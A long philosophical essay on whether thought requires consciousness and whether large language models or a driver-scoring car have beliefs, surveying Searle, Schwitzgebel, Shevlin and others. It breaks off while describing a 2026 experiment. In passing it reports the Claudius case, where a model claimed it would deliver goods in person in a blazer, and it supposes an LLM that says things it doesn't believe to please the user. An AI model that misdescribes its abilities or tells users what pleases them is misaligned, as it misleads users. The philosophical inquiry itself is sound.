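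Searle's argument starts from the fact that people always think of things in a particular way. A driver may want to overtake a white van without wanting to overtake her brother, even though he is driving it. He thinks that her conscious thoughts determine which way she is thinking of the van, but that her behaviour and the activity of her brain cells, described purely as cell activity, do not. He concludes that an unconscious desire can represent the van in one way and not another only because it could become conscious.

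By this principle, the scoring software's figure of 0.706 collisions per million miles is about the driver only in the derived sense that people use it to describe her. The steps in Marr's theory of vision also fail the test, so Searle would call them brain events that make vision work, not mental states.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything other than consciousness that would distinguish real meaning from an imitation. They add that cognitive scientists are unimpressed by this because of their field's successes. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) offers an alternative, the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, which explains what a state is about without mentioning consciousness.

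Ned Block attacked the words "in principle". Searle allowed that someone might have a desire for water that a blockage in the brain always kept unconscious. It would still count as a desire because the same brain state produces a conscious desire in other people. Block replied that many English speakers pronounce the "g" in "finger" but not in "singer", and seem to follow a rule that they can't bring to mind. If there were people with the same brain state who were conscious of using the rule, then by Searle's reasoning ordinary speakers would merely have a blockage, and their rule would be a mental state after all. We can imagine such people for any process in the brain, so the principle would rule out nothing.

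Searle needs a way to decide which blockages can keep a thought from becoming conscious without disqualifying it as a thought. Even a permissive standard wouldn't show that the car thinks, because no driver-scoring software has ever produced a conscious thought, as far as anyone knows.

### Does all meaning begin with experience?

Other philosophers have developed a broader theory in which consciousness explains how anything can be about something. It centers on phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness that a state has purely because of what it is like to be in it. The main idea, as Kriegel describes it in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, is that aboutness first arises in a certain kind of experience, and that words, pictures and unconscious states get theirs from that experience.

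In 2002, Terry Horgan and John Tienson argued that experience and aboutness are closely linked (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, 2016). Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as the colour of a pen lying in a certain place in a room, rather than just having a sensation of red. Horgan and Tienson conclude that her experience is about something by its nature. They also argue that conscious thoughts and desires have a feel of their own, which can't be separated from what they are about.

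Kriegel adds a thought experiment about a soul without a body, in an otherwise empty world, whose experiences are exactly like a person's. The soul has never had contact with a table or a pen, yet some of its states seem to have the same content as the person's. If they do, a state can be about something without any of the causal links to the world that Dretske thought essential.

These examples show at most that experience is enough for aboutness, not that aboutness requires it. Defenders of the stronger claim usually argue that causes and functions leave meaning too vague to settle whether a signal in a frog's eye means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", and that only experience can make meaning definite.

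Smithies replies that some unconscious states also have definite content. One of his examples is an illusion that makes a coin look larger or smaller than it is. People who reach for the coin reportedly open their fingers to the right width, so some part of the visual system must represent its size correctly. Later experiments found that the illusion can also affect how wide people open their fingers, which weakens the example. But Smithies also mentions bees and desert ants. Explaining how they find their way seems to require states that represent their surroundings, and nobody knows whether these insects are conscious.

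The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a "nonstarter" because so much mental activity is unconscious. This is a strong objection to the few philosophers who think that only experiences can be about anything. Most defenders allow that unconscious states can also be about things, as long as they depend somehow on conscious ones. Searle holds that an unconscious belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it could produce, while Horgan and Tienson hold that the content comes from the belief's links to conscious states.

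The car has no conscious states for its figures to be linked to, but on Kriegel's own account the figures might still be about something. He thinks an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about, and this interpreter need not be part of the system. The figure of 0.706 could then be about the driver in much the same way that the unconscious states in her brain are about things. But its meaning would still depend on the interpreter's experiences, since the car has none.

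### Thinking without seeing or hearing

A person might also argue that a machine can't think because thoughts come from the senses. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) discusses a thought experiment by the medieval philosopher Avicenna. God creates a man fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he can't feel them. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

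The floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any, and he thinks such a being is possible. It could think about logic, numbers, time and itself, and it could wonder whether something else had caused its thoughts. It couldn't think of anything as red or loud, and it could think of Montreal only through a description.

Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality find it only in perception and other sensory states, and on their view it is hard to see where a pure thinker's thoughts would get their content. But if Chalmers is right, a machine doesn't need senses to think. It doesn't follow that a machine can think without consciousness, because the floating man is aware of his own thinking and Chalmers expressly sets aside objections based on consciousness. A car is nearly the opposite of a pure thinker, because it has cameras and motion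 sensors but little that could count as thought.

### Would a zombie believe that the light is red?

In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. Few people think zombies exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on them, but many think we can coherently imagine them. A zombie driver would stop at red lights, complain about traffic and insist that it was conscious. The views in the table differ on whether such a driver would believe anything.

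| View | Does the zombie believe that the light is red? |
|---|---|
| A state is a belief because of what it does (Block) | Yes, since its state does everything that a person's belief does |
| Anything that works exactly as a person does is conscious | Zombies are impossible, so there is no such case |
| A belief must be able to become conscious (Searle) | No, since nothing in a zombie could |
| All aboutness begins with experience (Kriegel) | No, if there is no experience for its states to depend on |
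| A belief is a disposition to make conscious judgements (Smithies) | No, although it has states that are about the light |

Block's example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. We have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, but Block would say that Data thinks, because his inner states play the right part in producing his behaviour.

Smithies doesn't accept that behaviour has this special importance. He borrows Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who are fascinated by the weather but can't move or signal in any way. If they can believe that it is going to rain, then having a belief can't consist in being disposed to behave in a certain way.

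Smithies also argues that beliefs must be open to rational criticism. A driver who finds ice on one bend and concludes that every road in the county is icy is unreasonable. Her visual system works out the shape of the bend from the light reaching her eyes, but that process can't be reasonable or unreasonable, even when it goes wrong. He thinks the difference is that she can consciously judge that the roads are icy, whereas the steps in vision never reach consciousness.

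Perhaps the difference is instead that her beliefs connect with one another, while the steps in vision are isolated from the rest of her mind. Smithies tests this idea by imagining a woman whose brain stores a certain rule of grammar. She believes that if the rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she can consciously judge that the rule is correct but never puts the two thoughts together, she is being irrational, because she ought to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Now suppose that she can't consciously judge that the rule is correct, but the stored rule still leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies says that she then has no good reason for that conclusion. What she ought to conclude depends on what she can consciously judge, and a zombie can't consciously judge anything.

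The example doesn't establish that experience is what matters. A person who can consciously judge something can also report the judgment, question it and use it in an argument. A zombie could do all of this too. It could tell a police officer that it took the light to be green, hear a witness's account, and withdraw the claim. This may be enough to make the zombie open to rational criticism.

In *Book Symposium*, a discussion of Smithies's later work, Raleigh raises two related problems. First, Smithies accepts unconscious representations because scientific explanations need them, and the same reasoning might support treating zombies as rational. Second, if the same causes are at work in a person and her zombie twin, it is unclear how her experiences help explain why she holds her beliefs.

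The disagreement is partly about a word. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that removing experience from the concept of belief would leave "pseudobelief", which could largely explain behaviour. Smithies agrees that arguing over which of the two deserves the name "belief" would be pointless, and claims only that pseudobeliefs can't give anyone reasons.

### A robot that is partly a believer

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, thinks a zombie would be an in-between case of belief. On his view, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing her in a pair. Having the belief is just having enough of these dispositions, whatever internal processes produce them. He compares this to being an extravert. Extraverts'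 brains make them outgoing, but they count as extraverts because of how they act and feel.

He includes feelings because people care about them when they ask what someone believes. A woman choosing a present for a friend wants to know both what the friend will say and whether she will secretly hate it. If a creature called plaid dungarees hideous and avoided them, but on seeing a pair felt delight, or experienced only the sound of a trumpet, we would hesitate to say that it believed what it said. A zombie behaves in the right way but has no feelings, so it has one important part of the pattern and lacks another.

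The same would be true of a robot that behaved like a believer but had no experiences. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether advanced AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile, people will need to talk about what robots are going to do. Suppose a robot in a nursing home left some pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. When the robot goes to the drawer, its human colleagues will naturally say it thinks the pills are still there.

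Schwitzgebel suggests the word "belief*" for a state that has the behavioural part of belief, whether or not experience comes with it. He predicts that people will drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and that the meaning of "belief" will change until asking whether robots really believe things seems like a philosopher's quibble.

Driver-scoring software doesn't have even a belief* that its owner is a bad driver. A car with that belief* might keep a greater distance from other cars when she drove, or advise her to stay at home when the roads were icy. It might also tell her what was wrong with her driving, and drop the belief* if she improved. Tesla's software gives her a low score but does almost nothing else that would fit the belief*, so its lack of conscious experience is not the main obstacle to saying that it thinks she is a bad driver.

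### Responsibility without feeling

Whether thought requires consciousness affects what a machine could be responsible for. Semler argues that a being without experience could be a moral agent, meaning it could act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She considers four abilities a moral agent needs.

| Ability | How a being without experience could have it |
|---|---|
| Acting intentionally | It has beliefs, desires and intentions, which needn't involve feeling |
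| Having moral concepts | It knows that those in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, though not how pain feels |
| Responding to moral reasons | It rejects a quicker route home because taking it would injure a bystander |
| Understanding morality | It can explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases |

Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like.

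The philosopher Carissa Véliz disagrees. She thinks that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, but must have "a sense of what pleasure and pain are". Semler replies that people often understand a wrong without being able to imagine what the victim feels. We can't imagine being an octopus, for example, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples have all felt something, and that perhaps they couldn't understand suffering in others if they hadn't. No known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so she claims mainly to have shown that her opponents need to explain what feeling adds.

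Her argument also depends on the dispute about zombies. She assumes that beliefs and desires don't require consciousness, but if Searle or Smithies is right, a being without experience would lack the beliefs it needs to act for reasons.

### Could a being that feels nothing have interests?

A machine might also have interests that people ought to respect. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that any moral agent can also be wronged. If only conscious beings can be wronged, Semler's imagined agent would be an exception, because it would have duties to people who had no duties to it.

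Some philosophers doubt that a being must be conscious to be better or worse off. Many accept that things people never experience can still be good or bad for them. A woman who wants her friends to be honest with her may be worse off if they lie, even if she never finds out and feels just as happy. In a 2023 paper that Semler cites, Bradford challenges those who accept this view to explain why a being without experience couldn't be better or worse off too.

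One possible answer is that the lies harm the woman because she cares about honesty, and caring about something involves feeling. Semler thinks that a desire needn't involve any feeling. She gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker doesn't feel like anything, and Semler argues that the underlying desire to share her knowledge doesn't either. Thea may hope to feel fulfilled in the end, but Semler doubts that this feeling is part of wanting the marker.

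If a being can have interests because it has desires, even if it feels nothing, then it matters what counts as a desire. On McCarthy's account, a thermostat has the goal that the room should be OK, and anyone who cuts its wires prevents it from achieving that goal. Few people would say that this harms the thermostat. Anyone who thinks a machine could have interests without feeling therefore needs a stricter account of desire than McCarthy's account of goals.

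## Does the same reasoning give large language models beliefs?

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives "My phone thinks we're in the car park" as an example of harmless talk about machines. Nobody takes such remarks seriously enough to tell a watch to get the time right next time or a mail server to try harder. But people do tell chatbots to try harder, and it can work. In 2022, researchers found that LLMs did better on reasoning tasks when told to "think step by step". When a machine responds to such advice, users can easily forget that "thinks" was only shorthand.

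Shanahan imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew, but Bob understands that she is asking him a question, has some idea of what she already knows, and could check his answer on a map. The LLM inside BOT only calculates which words are likely to come next. The program around it puts hidden text before her question, with examples of a knowledgeable AI answering questions, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. The LLM produces "Burundi" in the same way that it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star".

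In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was recommending care with the word "belief", not making a claim about what LLMs ultimately are. Some readers had thought he was denying that LLMs could ever have beliefs. He thinks the word applies first of all when someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person who is asked whether a pot is full can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The word becomes more appropriate as engineers add abilities, such as taking in images, fetching web pages, running code, and finally controlling a robot.

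By this standard, "belief" suits today's chatbots better than it suited BOT, because many can examine photographs and search the web. Unlike BOT, a car that scores its driver can sense the road, but it does very little with what it senses.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes three views of LLMs. On the first, they are mindless machines, and ascribing mental states to them is false and inappropriate. On the second, they are mere role-players, and the ascriptions are useful but not literally true. On the third, they are minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

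People who consider LLMs mindless often argue that an LLM just predicts the next word, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Shevlin replies with an idea from David Marr's 1982 book on vision. Marr held that we can describe almost any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system does and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, people monitor whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold by comparing signals from warmth and cold sensors, which are nerve cells in the skin. Describing the nerve cells doesn't show that people aren't monitoring the temperature. Similarly, a description of an LLM in terms of beliefs could be true even if the LLM predicts words by multiplying large tables of numbers.

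In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also object to the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

These replies remove an objection to the claim that LLMs have beliefs, but they give no reason to accept that claim. Marr's levels also apply to Tesla's scoring software, which estimates risk by multiplying weights on computer chips, and none of this gives it beliefs.

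Shevlin accepts that the mechanism matters for some mental states. About 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet can still do tasks that others solve by picturing an object rotating. We say these people manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it, so imagery seems to require a certain mechanism as well as a certain ability. Shevlin calls such states "deep" and includes nausea among them. He thinks belief and desire are "shallow", meaning that very different mechanisms could produce them.

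Fodor would have disagreed about belief, since he thought it required inner sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add requirements that LLMs seem unlikely to meet, such as feeling bad when faced with evidence against a belief. Shevlin answers that whether belief has these requirements depends on what we want to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, which have opposite electrical responses to it. A theory of vertebrate vision has to mention the vertebrate kind, but a theory of vision in general has to cover both. A general theory of belief might likewise cover both people and LLMs.

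The same reasoning might also imply that chess computers have beliefs, which many would consider absurd. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are all about one game, while an LLM's cover almost everything people can put into words, and the LLM can combine them to reach new conclusions. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely it figures in reasoning. Some human mental states are already hard to classify. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't work out who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan places such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

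### Does role-play need a player?

In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested treating a chatbot as if it were playing a role. Users can then predict what it will say from the character's beliefs and desires, as readers do with a novel, without assuming that anything really has them.

This explanation works well for some of the strangest things chatbots say. Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a vending-machine business in its offices under the name Claudius. Claudius said it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It had no body, so it could not have been describing a real plan to wear those clothes, but a human shopkeeper might well say such a thing. Chatbots' claims to have feelings can be explained in the same way. Chatbots learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings, so they would make such claims whether or not they felt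 anything.

Shanahan's group avoided strong claims about whether LLMs have mental states. Shevlin considers a bolder version, on which LLMs only play roles and have no mental states of their own. The practical problem he sees is that users would have to keep resisting an impression that companies design their products to create. His main worry, though, is that a role needs something to play it. An actor improvising an angry man only pretends to be angry but really intends to seem angry, and this intention explains the performance. If a chatbot has no intentions, it is unclear what explains how well it stays in character.

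One possible answer is that LLMs work like a game the Surrealists invented in the 1920s. Each player adds words or a drawing to a composition after seeing only a fragment of what the others have done. The result often makes sense, although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits LLMs that have learned only to predict text, which tend to drift from one voice to another. It fits less well for the assistants that companies make by training these models further, which keep a steady character while they take in new information, search the web and work with other programs.

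Shevlin's argument shows that a chatbot isn't much like an actor with nobody inside. But a defender of the bolder view could drop the comparison with actors and say that training has produced a mechanism that continues a character consistently, much as Tesla's software scores drivers consistently without intending to. The question is then whether this mechanism is complicated and flexible enough to count as having beliefs, as Shevlin's third view proposes.

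### Inner maps and unstable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein say that having beliefs and desires requires both inner states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that LLMs represent the world.

Part of that evidence comes from the model that learned to play Othello. Its makers trained it on lists of moves and never described the board. They trained a second program to predict from the model's inner states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model seems to have built a map of the board because this helped it predict moves. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training also meets the requirement that representations come from a selection process. Dretske's rat acquired a state that means "the lamp is on" in a similar way, although it was trained with food.

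In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. If one of them invented a catapult and described it, Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand the message, because it has never seen anything on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure. They think a clever enough octopus might work out what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists form theories about things too small to see. They add that text about cats exists because of cats, so an LLM has an indirect causal link to cats, and that newer models also take in pictures.

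They find the evidence on action much less clear. Some LLM systems now write software by dividing a task into steps, testing the results and changing the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such a system wants the program to work and believes that a certain line is causing the error. But the user sets its goal, and it may start every session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour also comes from several sources, including its training, the company's instructions and the user's, and these need not give it a single set of desires.

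The first doubt seems weak, since employees also take their goals from other people. Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried that a small change in the wording of a question can change what an LLM does. One reply they consider is that each session may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a single agent may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

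Both replies could explain too much. If every inconsistency means there is a new agent or the old one is lying, then no behaviour could count against the claim that LLMs have beliefs. The claim that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world has the same problem. To avoid it, someone would have to say in advance how long an agent lasts, or what would please the user, and then test the predictions.

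Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to answer for philosophers who, like Fodor and Dretske, think beliefs are inner states. Researchers can inspect everything inside an LLM, which they can't do with a person, and may be able to find out whether its representations guide what it does.

### A name that nobody had used before

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares LLMs to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view and then raise a problem for it.

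If a page from a biography of Shakespeare accidentally falls into a photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare because the biographer was writing about him. LLMs write sentences that nobody has written before, but these can also get their meaning from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the words and the way they are combined come from people.

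Invented names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so its meaning would have to come from somewhere other than ChatGPT's training text.

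| Possible source of the name's meaning | Lederman and Mahowald's doubt |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers in training | A model without this training could probably do the task too |
| The people who built the model | Another team might build the same model just to measure how likely sentences are |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A program that produces random text might write the same prompt by chance |
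| The reader | A reader can also understand marks that the wind happened to make in sand |

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if those states explain its behaviour well, so they would count this as evidence that the model has them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that LLMs have beliefs, though they don't claim to have proved interpretationism. They also assume, without testing it, that LLMs can do such tasks reliably.

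The model may not have chosen anyone when it made up the name "Starlight". A person playing this game picks Robespierre first and then thinks of clues. An LLM that writes one word at a time could produce a vague clue, add others that fit it, and end up with a description of Robespierre. Researchers could check by keeping the first clue, that Starlight was "born in the 18th century", and having the model generate the rest many times. If the later clues always pointed to Robespierre, he was probably the choice from the start. If they sometimes pointed to Mozart, the model had no intention about Robespierre when it introduced the name.

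### Should we trust the impression that a chatbot understands?

Cappelen and Dever defend the strongest position, that LLMs are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it. From there they argue in small steps that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows something about it, and that it believes whatever it knows. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals.

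They present this as an argument from evidence, not a definition of the mind. They accept that a machine like Block's, which only looks up its replies, may be possible, but they don't think this weakens the evidence. Someone who sees Jones standing over a body with a knife has good reason to think Jones is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

Cappelen and Dever argue that people speak literally when they say ChatGPT answers them, because people take back loose talk when someone questions it. A man who says his refrigerator is angry with him will admit, if asked, that he only means the ice machine keeps turning off. But a traveller who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and mention how detailed the directions were. By this test, "my car thinks I'm a bad driver" is probably loose talk, since most drivers would say they only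 meant their score was low.

The test shows whether people mean what they say, but they may mean less by "told" than Cappelen and Dever need. The traveller would insist just as firmly that a guidebook really told her which train to take, yet nobody concludes that the guidebook knows the way or wants her to arrive. The inference from ChatGPT's answers to its knowing and intending things works only if it tells her things as a person does, which the sceptic doubts.

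Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at recognising minds, and would put their accuracy well above 99%. People almost never think that a pavement has beliefs or that a neighbour has none. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so this record does not show how accurately people judge language models.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more cautious version of this reasoning. They think we should ascribe simple states such as beliefs to a system that seems to have them, unless we have a reason not to, but should be more careful about ascribing consciousness. If we had written to a pen pal for years and found that she had a coherent view of the world, we would assume she had a mind, even though we had never met her. Learning that she was a machine wouldn't, by itself, be a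 reason to change our minds.

One possible reason not to ascribe beliefs to LLMs is that they fail at tasks that seem easy. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. LLMs have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make strange mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. But a defender of LLMs can't explain away every failure like this. The explanation for "strawberry" is good because it also predicts that LLMs will fail at other tasks that depend on seeing individual letters.

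### Do the car and ELIZA have quasi-beliefs?

Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing something, whether or not it really does. People have quasi-beliefs too. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda while disagreeing about whether it really believes this.

We can try the term on simpler machines, such as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA searched for certain words in what its user typed and followed a script to turn the sentence into a reply. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might output a question about whether talking to it would help her not to be unhappy.

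| System | Possible quasi-belief | What it helps us predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's scoring software | "This driver is likely to crash" | A low score, though the formula predicts the exact figure |
| Distraction camera | "The driver has looked down for too long" | A warning |
| ELIZA | "This user is unhappy" | Perhaps the next reply |
| A current chatbot | "This user is worried about her driving score" | Replies to many different questions, including some that nobody foresaw |

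If any successful interpretation is enough, all four systems have quasi-beliefs, and so does McCarthy's thermostat. We then learn almost nothing about LLMs by saying that they have them. We could instead require, as Dennett might for beliefs, that no better description exists. The car would fail because its formula describes it better, and ELIZA would fail because its script does. A chatbot might pass. But the difference between chatbots and ELIZA would then come from the stricter standard, and the word "quasi-belief" doesn't specify which standard to use.

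A more useful comparison is how much each system does with a quasi-belief. Suppose the driver explains that she braked hard because her passenger was having a seizure. Tesla's software cannot accept this explanation as input. ELIZA might pick out the word "passenger" or "because" and ask her to go on. A current chatbot can reply that stopping was reasonable, ask whether the passenger is all right, and say that the score is unfair to her in this case. It can respond similarly to an excuse its makers never considered.

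ELIZA also tests Cappelen and Dever's claim that people recognise minds well, because some of its users credited it with understanding. They reply that such mistakes didn't last. A company vice-president typed messages to ELIZA, thinking he was writing to a person. After four sentences from the program, he replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person. Interpreting ELIZA as having beliefs stopped working within minutes, whereas interpreting current chatbots that way can keep working through hours of conversation. This is better evidence than anyone had for ELIZA, but it is evidence of how far the interpretation works rather than why it works.

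Interpretationists like Dennett hold that a quasi-belief that predicts behaviour reliably and in detail is simply a belief. Searle would say that a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, however many it has, only look like beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" helps them describe their disagreement without requiring either to concede anything.

### Thinking by association alone

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that LLMs don't think. Gottlieb and colleagues set out Stoljar and Zhang's argument in two premises. The first is that if LLMs think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. The second is that if LLMs think, they are not rational. Together, the premises imply that LLMs don't think.

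The argument for the second premise is that an LLM's starting beliefs would all be about words. It might believe that "Burundi" often comes after a certain series of words, but this gives it no good reason to conclude that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as nobody learns anything about stars from knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle". An LLM that drew conclusions about the world from facts about words would constantly make this kind of mistake. The Othello model casts some doubt on this premise, because it received only lists of moves, yet its inner states seem to represent the squares of the board as well as the text of the lists.

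Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework concludes that the student inferred badly, not that the student made no inference. Inferring is a kind of thinking, so something that always infers badly is still thinking.

This is true once we know that a system makes inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang doubt that we could have a reason to say it does if its beliefs never supported one another. McCarthy's criteria support their doubt, since he would reject any set of beliefs that made a thermostat irrational. But most of what the maths student says and does makes sense, so her teacher has a reason to treat her mistakes as mistakes in reasoning.

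Gottlieb and colleagues then suggest that an LLM's thinking might instead be neither rational nor irrational, because it consists only of associations, which conditioning can change but reasons can't. They claim only that LLMs probably think this way if they think at all.

Chatbots do seem to respond to reasons. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, ChatGPT names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference*. When a user points out that it was Gareth Evans, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. But the correction is also new text, which may simply make the name "Evans" more likely to come next. Changing the answer just as readily after a false or irrelevant correction would look more like association. If the chatbot and its answers yielded to good objections but not to bad ones, even on unfamiliar subjects, it would be hard to say that reasons make no difference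 to it.

Even if LLMs only associate, it doesn't follow that software which updates its weights every night is thinking when it links hard braking with collisions. Gottlieb and colleagues mean associations between thoughts, so both the software and LLMs would need to have thoughts before they could associate in this sense.

### Which thing would have the beliefs?

If a chatbot has beliefs, it is not obvious what "the chatbot" refers to. It could be the trained model that all users share, a single conversation, or a persona (the character the chatbot presents).

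| Possible believer | Something it might believe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "Burundi is south of Rwanda" | It does nothing until a program runs it |
| One conversation | "This user's score is 78" | It may last only a few minutes |
| A persona | "I'll be wearing a red tie" | The belief may have no connection with anything the system can do |

Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of a language model's beliefs, because the model on its own is completely passive. He allows that it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model's fixed weights might hold something like standing beliefs, such as a person's belief that Switzerland is a country, while the activity during a conversation would be more like having a thought. They also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a belief must be able to change in response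 to strong evidence. The weights don't change while people use the model, so if Helton is right, the weights can't hold beliefs. But what the system takes to be true within a conversation can change, because a user can correct it.

Treating each conversation as a separate believer also avoids some contradictions. Suppose one driver persuades a chatbot that a hard stop was necessary, while another persuades it that an identical stop was reckless. If the model is the believer, it holds both opinions at once, whereas separate conversations would be two believers who disagree. But there would then be an enormous number of believers, most of which would stop existing, or at least stop doing anything, when their users closed the window. Some chatbots also keep a memory for each user, which links that user's conversations and makes it harder to say where one believer ends.

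A single conversation can also contain several personas. The driver might ask for a debate about her braking in which a strict examiner says that she drives badly and a forgiving uncle says that she doesn't. Neither opinion seems to be the chatbot's own, and if anything has beliefs here, it seems to be whatever produces both personas. But most chatbots present one persona, the helpful assistant, throughout. If this persona's opinions also guide what the system does, such as which web pages it looks up, there is less reason to separate the persona from whatever produces it.

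Gottlieb and colleagues mostly treat the model, rather than a single conversation with it, as the possible believer, and hope that nothing in their argument depends on this choice. The choice does matter when a driver describes her trip to a chatbot and then tells a friend, "ChatGPT thinks I'm a bad driver". The friend can describe the same trip more kindly in a new conversation and get the opposite verdict. ChatGPT has then contradicted itself if the model is the believer, but not if each conversation is a separate believer.

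## Does treating a language model as a believer predict what it does?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well an observer who works out an LLM's degree of belief from some of its answers can predict the others. This predictive success is what matters to interpretationists, though Smolin and Wilder don't argue that interpretationism is true.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

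Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the LLM reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a record of a Werewolf game, in which players try to find the werewolves among them, and the unknown fact is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and forecasts whether one group of participants gave higher answers on average than another.

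The researchers asked each LLM 16 questions about every case. Three ask how likely the fact is, and the other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In one of the 13, the LLM must decide for itself how likely the disease has to be for a yes. The other 12 set that standard in one of three ways.

| Probability threshold | Bet that the patient has the disease | Cost of mistakes |
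|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a needless test |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

The three instructions in each row are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, for example, pays off on average if the probability of disease is above 10%.

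Smolin and Wilder then give each case a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They read it as the LLM's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no question, the chance of a yes depends only on z:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

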